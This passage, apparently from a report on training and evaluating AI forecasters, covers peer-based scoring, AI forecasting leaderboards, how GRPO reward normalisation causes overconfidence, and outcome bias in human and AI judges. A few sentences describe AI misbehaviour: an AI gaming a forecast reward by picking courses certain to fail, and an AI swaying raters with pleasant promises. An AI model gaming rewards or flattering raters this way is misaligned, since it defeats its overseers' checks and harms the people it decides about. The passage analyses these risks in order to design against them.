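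1. Remove that forecaster and that question from the data.
2. Use the results of the other questions to learn which combination of the remaining forecasters is most accurate. In practice, this can mean picking the top 5% or so.
3. Combine those forecasters' answers to the removed question, for example by averaging them.
4. Take the squared difference between this combined forecast and the one being scored.

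The method repeats this for every forecaster and question, and the lowest total wins. Results still matter, because they determine which peers count.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They drew random sets of 5 to 40 questions, scored everyone on them, and checked how well the scores predicted ordinary squared error on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted it better than ordinary scores in both competitions, though the improvement was smaller in the second. The improvement also shrank as the number of questions grew, because ordinary scores become less noisy with more results. The exact share of top peers made little difference.

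These tests measured the correlation across all the forecasters, which depends a lot on telling poor forecasters from decent ones, so they don't directly show how often WOMAC finds the best one. Past data also can't show whether WOMAC makes contestants more honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that honesty is an equilibrium when the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for scoring against WOMAC's estimates of those probabilities.

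WOMAC works badly for a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose 99 job-training AIs see only the applicants' files and forecast 62% for everyone. The hundredth AI has also read the interview transcripts and correctly forecasts 82% for half the applicants and 42% for the rest. WOMAC compares it with peers that all forecast 62%, so its penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 per applicant. WOMAC compares each of the other AIs with the average of a top group of about five that includes the better-informed AI. That average is 66% or 58%, so their penalty is 0.0016 per applicant, and the best forecaster ranks last.

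After about 150 applicants, ordinary Brier scores would show the advantage of the AI that read the transcripts (at 5% significance and 80% power), but WOMAC would still rank it last after a million. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that forecasters' errors are independent given the true probability, so that averaging many forecasts gets closer to the truth. AIs that are all missing the same information don't meet that assumption. If ten of the 100 AIs had read the transcripts, they would fill the top group and WOMAC would favour them, so the problem mainly affects an AI with few or no equals. An overseer looking for unusual insight should therefore use WOMAC only alongside scores based on the actual results.

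### AI forecasting leaderboards

The best AI forecasters now score about as well as the best humans, and current leaderboards are too noisy to show which are ahead. The human benchmark is usually a group of "superforecasters". The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, first gave this title to the top 2% of its contestants.

ForecastBench is a leaderboard that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and half are generated from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That doesn't prove they are equally good, and the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different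 questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that some of the platform questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, aren't the kind decision-makers need help with. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

A market price is a harder benchmark to beat. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the price on the due date. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Part of the shortfall comes from older information, since copying the ten-day-old price would have given a Brier score about 0.008 worse than that of the due-date price.

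Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. But about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would be expected to pass the threshold by chance. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose forecasts have not changed since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for its position on the same leaderboard, and the data still include the luck that helped it get there.

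Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI "bots" and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The smaller gap is well within the range of luck. The table shows which of these comparisons are hard to explain by chance:

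| Comparison | Result | Probably more than chance? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries and the market | Entries worse | Yes | Dominus |
| Cassi and the market | Cassi better by 0.022 in Brier score | Only if tested alone (p = 0.004) | Dominus |
| Superforecasters and the market | Superforecasters better by 0.017 | Only if tested alone (p = 0.017) | Dominus |
| Cassi and superforecasters | Cassi slightly ahead | No (p = 0.41) | Forecasting Research Institute |
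| Professionals and top bots, second quarter of 2025 | Professionals ahead by 20 points | Yes | Wilson |
| Professionals and top bots, summer 2026 | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points | No (p = 0.935) | Wilson |

Leaderboards are much better at separating good forecasters from bad ones than at ordering those near the top. *Beyond Brier* reports a reliability of 0.87 over 25 rounds for rankings by Brier score on random halves of the questions. Those forecasters ranged widely in ability. Reliability is lower among forecasters who are nearly equal, because their skill varies less while luck affects their scores just as much.

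Success in a second contest is stronger evidence of skill than a narrow lead in one. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that Cassi's bot was also fourth in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, partway through the contest. Bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes a competing bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes from ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The evidence that they equal the best humans is stronger than the evidence that they beat them.

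Trading profits are an even noisier measure. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) relays founders' claims that their AIs have made money by trading, and notes that one of these successes could be luck. Suppose an AI has a real advantage of 10% a year over the market and luck moves its annual return by 20 points. It would need about 31 years of trading to show this advantage at 5% significance and 80% power. A short live contest between models is very weak evidence of which is better. If six models have no advantage, and luck moves each one's monthly return by 10 points independently, the winner will be up about 13% on average after a month. An AI that makes many small, unrelated trades could demonstrate an advantage sooner.

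### Forecasters who stayed accurate

Luck is not a plausible explanation for superforecasters' sustained accuracy. Aldous quotes a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which reports that superforecasters "maintained high accuracy across hundreds of questions" and defied the expected regression toward the mean two years in a row. If they had earned their title only through luck, their advantage would have disappeared the following year. With a reliability of 0.4, it would have shrunk to 40% of its original size.

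The tournament paradox is consistent with this result because it concerns a single winner in a contest with some almost perfect forecasters, whereas the Good Judgment Project selected a whole group. Even the best human forecasters may also be far enough from the true probabilities that being more accurate still improves their chances of winning.

However, the superforecasters' sustained performance reflects the help they received as well as the ability for which they were selected. Even skilled people who win a noisy contest should do a little worse the next time, so the absence of any decline suggests that something besides skill helped them. After selecting them, the organisers put them together in elite teams. Good Judgment also credits training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts, according to Sempere and Lawsen.

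An agency can test its own winners in the same way. It could take the five job-training systems with the best records, leave them unchanged, and test each one on 400 new applicants alongside some systems it had not selected. The luck that helped the five get chosen would inflate their first results but not their new ones. If their lead over the unselected systems fell from 5 points to 2, then 2 points would be the better estimate of their advantage.

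## Does training on noisy outcomes teach calibration?

Training on noisy outcomes can teach an AI to state accurate probabilities, provided the reward is a proper scoring rule and the training method does not distort it. Luck affects every reward, but over many results it does not make any wrong forecast score better than the accurate one.

Suppose an AI forecasts whether applicants from a certain group will find work, and 62% of them do. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, so a smaller error earns a higher reward. If the forecast is q and the result x is 1 or 0, a small increase in q changes the reward at a rate of 2(x − q). A success therefore pushes the forecast up and a failure pushes it down, by amounts that depend on the current forecast:

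| Current forecast | Push after a success | Push after a failure | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.24 |
| 62% | +0.76 | −1.24 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.40 | −1.60 | −0.36 |

The pushes balance only when the forecast is 62%, the true probability, which nobody has told the AI. At 80%, most results still push the forecast up, away from 62%, but it comes down because each failure pushes four times as hard as each success. Calibration therefore depends on the size of the pushes as well as their direction.

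### Right-or-wrong rewards

Developers who train models on mathematics usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The equivalent in forecasting is to count a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%. A forecast of 70% then gets the same reward as one of 99%. For the group above, any forecast over 50% has an expected reward of 0.62, so training does not favour 62% over 99%.

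The effect is worse if the model answers only "yes" or "no" and the overseer measures its confidence by how often it says "yes". A model that says "yes" 62% of the time is right in 52.9% of cases, but one that always says "yes" is right in 62%. Training therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. It also describes a simple fix, which is to subtract from the reward the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. On average, this changes the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score.

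Another repair is to have the model state its confidence and to score that too. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), ordinary right-or-wrong training made language models less calibrated when they answered questions, while adding a Brier term improved calibration and kept accuracy high. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

**c − (q − c)²**

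For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's probability of being correct.

Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against the log score, whose penalties have no upper limit. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. With the log score in place of the Brier term, an honest model's expected reward would be 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. With the Brier term, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.16, which is better than 0. The problem does not arise when the question is fixed and the model only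 states a probability, because it can't switch to an easier question.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. When only correctness was rewarded, the model's confidence was so unreliable that it would have scored better by always stating zero. The formula above fixed this, but the model then answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, so training barely rewarded guessing. Adding an extra point for a correct answer raised the expected reward of that guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" then appeared in about 4% of responses, and the model became more accurate without losing calibration.

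### How GRPO breaks a proper reward

Even with a proper reward, the training algorithm can make a model overconfident. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a popular way to train models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often between 4 and 16. The software scores each response and calculates its advantage over the rest of the group:

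**advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The division puts all questions on the same scale, which can make training more stable, but it also removes the difference between large and small errors.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the group contains just two forecasts, one of 70% and one of 90%. With the Brier score as the reward, their advantages are:

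| | 70% forecast, no division | 90% forecast, no division | 70% forecast, with division | 90% forecast, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.04 | +0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | +0.16 | −0.16 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the 90% forecast loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does, so training favours the honest forecast. The division makes every gain +1 and every loss −1, so training favours the 90% forecast, which gains seven times out of ten.

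For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximate formula. Let r₁(q) be the reward for forecast q if the event happens and r₀(q) the reward if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's forecasts in each case, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations within a group. The expected advantage of forecast q under GRPO is roughly

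**p(r₁(q) − μ₁) / (σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)(r₀(q) − μ₀) / (σ₀ + ε)**

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Without the two denominators, this would be the true expected advantage. If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the division would change only the scale. But when most forecasts are above 50%, their scores differ more if the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain from it.

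Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that this has the same effect as training the model towards a false probability. To find it, they divide the true probability of each outcome by that outcome's σ (plus ε) and rescale the results to add up to 1. For the Brier score, if the forecasts in a group are close together, σ₁ is proportional to 1 − q and σ₀ to q. The false target then follows a simple rule, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

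**odds of the false target = true odds × odds of the current forecast**

If the true probability is 62% and the model forecasts 62%, the false target is 73%. Once the model's forecast reaches 73%, the target moves to 81%, and so on. Forecasts drift towards 100% for events that are more likely than not and towards 0% for unlikely events. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes.

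Bereket and Leskovec saw this drift in an experiment. They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability. They then used the log score as the reward to train a very simple model that could state any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. GRPO drove the model to forecast 99% for categories whose true probability was above 50% and 1% for those below.

They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene experiments. The question was whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. The table gives the expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened:

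| Training method | Made-up questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The alternative algorithms RLOO and PPO don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec found that all four methods were about equally accurate when they counted only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. An overseer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

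Neither test covered a social domain. The made-up questions had fixed probabilities and about 500 results per category, so their data were far cleaner than data from a job market. The gene experiments took place in a laboratory, and the researchers selected the examples so that half had strong effects.

### Training on real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, tested GRPO with and without the division on questions from Polymarket, using the Brier score as the reward. The 14-billion-parameter model saw news headlines from before each forecast date. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. Some questions have nearly certain answers, but the model trained with standard GRPO also gave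 a 0% chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

Removing the division caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text when they trained on a larger set of more than 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated. The resulting model was better calibrated than OpenAI's o1, which had a calibration error of 0.093. Polymarket's prices were more accurate than the model's forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.151, and slightly better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.043.

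Chandak and colleagues used about 52,000 open-ended questions that language models had written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They chose open-ended questions partly because a model that reasons badly will still be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. An open-ended question, such as who will become prime minister, is much harder to get right by luck. They also left out the division. Their model became better calibrated on new forecasting questions and on tests of general knowledge and science.

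In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening for eight days, the models searched the web and forecast up to 500 events for the next day. The software calculated the Brier rewards once the outcomes were known. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration all improved. *FutureWorld* cites the original GRPO and doesn't mention removing the division, so its results may be an exception to the pattern above. Eight days may have been too short for the drift to outweigh the improvements. The models could also look up prediction-market odds, so some of the gain may have come from learning to find and copy them.

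Later studies have mostly left out the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always predicting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models it was compared with. The post gives no calibration figure, but it reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded.

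*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules by training the same model with each. In theory, every one of these rules gives the true probability the best expected score, but the calibration error ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a rule sensitive mainly to forecasts near 50%. That rule barely distinguishes a 5% forecast from a 10% one, and only 28.5% of the test events happened, which may explain why it did worst. However, the main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences could be luck.

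The table compares the main results:

| Study | Training questions | Division | Forecast accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Over 100,000 | Removed | Brier score 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 54,000 | Removed | Improved | Improved |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | Removed | Score 38.6 → 45.8 | Not reported |
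| Han and colleagues | Up to 500 a day for 8 days | No removal mentioned | Improved | Improved |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), Brier reward | 7,076 | Removed | Brier score 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

The strongest evidence about the division on real events comes from Ye and colleagues. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts at several dates before each result. They then compared versions that differed only in the division, using a form of the Brier score that covers several possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2:

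| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

An unusable forecast counted as 2, the worst possible score, which accounts for about half of the gap in the first row. The second row is a cleaner comparison because both versions had few unusable forecasts, and the gap is just as large. Both versions picked the right outcome about equally often. They differed mainly in calibration, and the version trained with the division was overconfident.

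Ye and colleagues also tested what their main model, trained without the division, had learned. When it and the original model read the same news articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Other models' scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when they used articles the trained model had found. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to turn evidence into probabilities rather than to find better evidence.

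### Smoother targets

A Brier reward doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a Brier reward to train a model to judge whether its own answers to quiz questions were wrong. Its calibration error on quiz questions fell from 0.420 to 0.157. On school mathematics problems, which were not in its training, the error was 0.333, no better than the original model's 0.322. They describe GRPO as using normalised rewards, so the normalisation may partly explain this result, but they did not test the method without it.

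They got better results by replacing the right-or-wrong label with an estimated probability of error. To estimate it, they had the original model answer each question several times, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted that measure into a probability. Training on these probabilities lowered the calibration error to 0.072 on quiz questions and 0.032 on mathematics.

For real events, a market price can serve as a smoother training target than the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that prices are better labels when there are few similar events and outcomes are better when there are many. If the true probability is 62% and the market is always 10 points off, the price has a squared error of 0.01. As an estimate of the true probability, a single outcome has an expected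 squared error of 0.2356, and the average of N independent outcomes has 0.2356/N. The average therefore becomes more accurate than the price at about 24 comparable events.

A model trained only on prediction market prices will also learn the market's mistakes. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports that stable training was easier to get from Polymarket prices, but describes a later switch to real results. An employment agency can't train on prices, because nobody runs a market on whether a particular applicant will find work.

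### When the AI acts

One result is enough to score every forecast an AI might have made. If Dana finds work, the software can calculate the score that a forecast of 50%, 62% or 90% would have received. But it can't score the courses Dana didn't take, because their results are unknown.

An AI that chooses courses therefore learns more slowly. Estimating one course's success rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes about 260 applicants. Estimating the rates for ten courses takes about 2,600, because each applicant takes only one course. GRPO is also harder to apply. It can score eight forecasts against the same event, so they all share the same luck, but the agency can't send Dana on eight courses to compare the results. It would have to compare eight different people or use a simulator.

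Training on small batches will often reinforce lucky actions. Suppose each update uses 32 applicants, with 16 assigned by the 62% policy and 16 by the 60% policy. The worse policy places more people in about 38% of batches and the better one in about 47%, with ties in the rest. If each update changes the AI only slightly, training will still favor the better policy over thousands of batches.

That works only if the AI keeps trying both options. Suppose it knows from long experience that welding places 60% of a group in jobs, and it tries nursing, which would place 62%, on 20 people. About a third of the time, fewer than 12 of them will find work, so nursing will look worse than welding. If the AI then gives up on nursing, it will get no more results to correct the mistake unless the agency keeps assigning a few applicants at random.

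A right-or-wrong reward is less of a problem for actions than for forecasts. If the agency wants as many people as possible in work, it can give the AI a reward of 1 for each person who finds a job, which correctly favours the 62% policy. But this reward teaches the AI only which course to choose, so the agency may also want the AI to state each applicant's chances.

Rewarding an AI for both good outcomes and accurate forecasts can distort its choices. Under the formula from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, an AI that forecasts honestly expects a reward of p² for each applicant, where p is the applicant's chance of finding work. Suppose it can assign a mentor to raise one applicant's chance from 80% to 90%, or another's from 20% to 35%. The second option gets more people into work on average, but it adds only 0.08 to the expected reward, compared with 0.17 for the first. Rewarding forecasts alone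 would be worse, since an AI could earn a perfect score by choosing courses that were certain to fail and predicting failure. Jenane and colleagues avoid this kind of problem by fixing the model's answers before they train it to judge them. An agency could do the same by training the AI's forecasts separately from its choice of courses.

Attitudes to risk also matter when the AI acts. Training favours the highest average reward, so the reward determines which risks the AI will take. Suppose the reward is an applicant's first-year pay. A course that leads half its students to jobs paying $45,000 and the rest to nothing averages $22,500, which is more than a course that leads everyone to $20,000. An agency that prefers the second course has to build that preference into the reward, for example by using the square root of pay, which averages 106 for the first course and 141 for the second. More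 data can't settle this choice because it depends on values. A forecaster doesn't face it, since an event's probability doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can unintentionally change how the AI treats risk. Suppose a simulator offers a safe option that always earns 0 and a provider that earns +1 nine times out of ten but −20 the other time, when it leaves someone deep in debt. The provider's average reward is −1.1, so the AI should avoid it. But in a group of two, with one of each option, the division turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1. The provider's average advantage becomes +0.8, so training would teach the AI to accept rare disasters in return for frequent small gains.

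### What the training data must be like

Even with the right reward and algorithm, the AI can learn only the frequencies in its training data. Questions that give away their answers are one danger. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, even though they had instructed the model that wrote them not to reveal it. Training on the raw questions made forecasts worse, probably because the model learned to look for clues. Training on 10,000 fully cleaned questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the leaked answers.

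Training on the same outcomes repeatedly causes a similar problem. Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed each question to their model only once, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Once a model has memorized that an event happened, its best-scoring forecast for that question is 100%, so training rewards memorization instead of judgment. An agency with records of only a few thousand past applicants may be tempted to train on them repeatedly.

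Missing results can also bias what the AI learns. *FutureWorld* dropped about 36% of its questions because their results were not available on time. Suppose an agency surveys its applicants and hears back from everyone who found work but only half of those who didn't. If the true success rate is 62%, the survey will show 77%. An AI trained on the survey would learn to predict 77%, and it would look perfectly calibrated when checked against the same survey.

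Changing conditions can also undo calibration. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic forecasts during a boom may do badly in a downturn.

Outcome training can therefore produce calibrated forecasts if it uses a proper reward without GRPO's division and has suitable data. It needs many fresh, fairly complete results from conditions like those the AI will face. News and market questions come close to providing such data because they are plentiful and many resolve within weeks. Job placements are harder to learn from, since each result takes a year and depends on the course the AI chose. None of these experiments trained an AI on the results of its own decisions about people, so an agency would need to check calibration on new applicants, separately for each course.

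## What does a reward model learn when its labels reflect luck?

A reward model trained on lucky and unlucky results can still learn which decisions are better on average. But when the difference is small, it needs thousands of comparisons, and even a perfect reward model will barely beat chance at predicting individual results. Human raters who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. If they don't know, an AI can win them over with pleasant promises.

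### Learning scores from comparisons

Developers can reward an AI directly for results, or they can put a reward model in between. They usually train the reward model on pairs of outputs, with a label showing which of the two a rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects these labels to scores. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

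**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If A and B have equal scores, the model gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The loss for each pair is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss. If the model gives A a 60% chance, a label for A widens A's lead in proportion to 0.4, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.6. These changes cancel out on average when raters choose A 60% of the time, so the method can handle conflicting labels.

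Suppose the agency uses results as labels. It pairs one applicant from each job-training policy, labels the assignment of the one who finds work as better, and drops pairs with the same result. The better policy wins 24.8% of all pairs and loses 22.8%, so it wins 52.1% of the remaining pairs. Its lead in fitted reward is ln(0.521/0.479) = 0.084, which is exactly the difference between the log odds of the two policies' job-finding rates, 62% and 60%. With enough pairs, the reward model recovers the true gap even though nearly half of the labels favour the worse policy.

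Accuracy is a poor way to test such a model. Even a perfect reward model picks the winner in only 52.1% of pairs, because luck decides the rest:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the better policy 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.6923 |
| Gives the better policy 90% | 52.1% | 1.158 |
| Gives each policy 50% | 50% | 0.6931 |
| Gives the worse policy 52.1% | 47.9% | 0.6958 |

On 1,000 test pairs, the perfect model would score below 50% about 9% of the time. To distinguish it from a coin flip at 5% significance and 80% power, the agency would need about 4,400 untied pairs. It would have to collect about 9,300 pairs to get that many, and comparing the two success rates directly would also take about 9,300 applicants per policy.

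High accuracy can be misleading too. Suppose the pairs mix applicants from the stronger half, who have an 82% chance of finding work, and the weaker half, who have a 42% chance. A reward model that scores applicants by strength and ignores the course would pick the winner in 71% of untied pairs. But when the AI chooses a course for Dana, the applicant is the same for every option, so this reward model would give all the courses the same score and the AI would not learn which is better.

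There is also a limit to how well a model can predict human raters' labels, because people don't always agree with themselves. In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava had 58 students choose between safe and risky prospects, then face the same problems again one or two weeks later. Typical agreement between a student's first and second answers was a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the choices split evenly between safe and risky overall, people repeated 62.5% of them, and no model could predict more than 75%. Some published models had matched people's choices better than these students matched their own, which Sifar and Srivastava think may be due to overfitting.

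### Correcting noisy labels

Some methods try to correct for errors in the labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each output is truly good or bad and that mistakes have flipped some of the labels. It uses a small set of checked labels to estimate how often flips occur for different outputs, then adjusts the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Its reward models were more accurate than those trained with earlier correction methods, which generally assume the same flip rate for every output.

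This approach suits raters who misread an answer, but it does little about luck. Let μ be the share of good outputs with a bad label, and ν the share of bad outputs with a good label. The corrected label is

**(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)**

If we call the 62% policy's assignments good and the 60% policy's bad, μ is 0.38 and ν is 0.60, so the denominator is only 0.02. Each success then counts as +20 and each failure as −30. The corrected labels average 1 for the good assignments and 0 for the bad ones, as they should. But they vary so much that telling the averages apart still takes about 9,300 applicants per policy. The agency would also struggle to find checked labels, because checking a result doesn't show whether the assignment was good.

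### Raters who know the result

Human raters could in principle solve this problem by judging the decision and ignoring the luck, but psychologists have found that people do this badly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes two of the biases involved. The first is outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey demonstrated in 1988 by showing that people rate the same decision as worse when it happens to end badly. Experiments on this bias keep the probabilities constant, and some tell participants what they are, so the outcome gives participants no new information about the decision. The second is hindsight bias, which Fischhoff described in 1975. It changes people's estimates of the probabilities, so those who know what happened think it was more likely all along.

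A rater with hindsight bias might conclude that anyone could have predicted Dana's unemployment, while one with outcome bias might accept that she had a 62% chance of finding work and still mark the assignment down.

The effect can be large. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the British behavioural-science organisation BIT, reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. Participants imagined being a taxi driver choosing between two routes to the airport. A very accurate app reported that 15% of drivers arrived late on one route and 11% on the other. The participants read that they had taken the better route, and half read that the passenger had missed the flight. Among people without AI help, the share choosing the worse route for the next trip was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight than after the good result.

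One late arrival is almost no reason to switch, because even if the app's 11% came from only 100 trips, another late one would raise it to just 11.9%. When participants saw an AI's advice before answering, the difference fell to 10 points. But only 70% of that group finished the survey, compared with 94% of the group without AI, so some of the improvement may be due to who dropped out. The experiment also asked people what they would do next, which only indirectly measures how they would rate the original decision.

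To see how this bias could affect a reward model, suppose raters recognise the better policy's assignment 70% of the time when they don't know the results. Suppose also that when they see the results, they always favour the applicant who found work and use their own judgment only for ties. They are then right in 52.1% of the untied pairs and 70% of the ties, or 61.5% overall. The reward model would need about three times as many comparisons to learn which policy is better as it would if the raters hadn't seen the results.

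### Can AI judges set the result aside?

Language models now do much of the rating, and researchers have tested these AI judges for many biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures 12, including preferences for longer answers and for answers that appeal to authority, and finds that even strong judges and reward models are prone to several of them. It does not measure outcome bias, in which knowing how a decision turned out affects how a judge rates it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a closer match called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge checks only the final result and ignores errors in the reasoning. That bias concerns answers that are right or wrong, but outcome bias also affects ratings of sound decisions that end badly.

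An agency could test its AI judge for outcome bias at little expense. It would have the judge score the assignments in the same applicant files twice, changing only whether the person found work, and compare the average scores.

Two papers study hindsight bias in language models more directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a model's estimates move toward the true value once the model has seen it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimates how likely an outcome is. In separate conversations, it is told that the outcome happened and estimates what it would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. The effect of knowing the outcome is measured as the average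 rise from the first estimate to the later one.

Jhang mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce this and several other biases, and found that it did not do so reliably. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed the predicted direction, and the only effect larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance was an increase in error. Jhang also cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines showed shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

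Telling a model to ignore something can backfire. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two older models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the file left out the person's race and gender. The table gives the average distance between the two answers, in log odds:

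| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' favouritism toward particular groups, but moved individual decisions further from the ones the models made without the information. Giving a model the answer of a fresh copy that had never seen the information worked much better. Christian and Mazor tested race, gender and users' opinions, so we don't know whether instructions would fail in the same way when the information is an outcome. But their remedy is easy to apply to outcomes, because a judge can't react to a result that isn't in the file.

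Hiding the result from a model may not prevent hindsight if the model learned the result in training. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models economic data from past months and asked for market predictions. Adding the date widened the gap in pessimism between crisis months and calm ones in all six models from the 2026 generation. When Jia attached a false date to the data, the pessimism tended to follow it. Jia also cites a study by Li and colleagues in which models told to ignore everything after a certain date still had a 52% performance gap compared with true ignorance.

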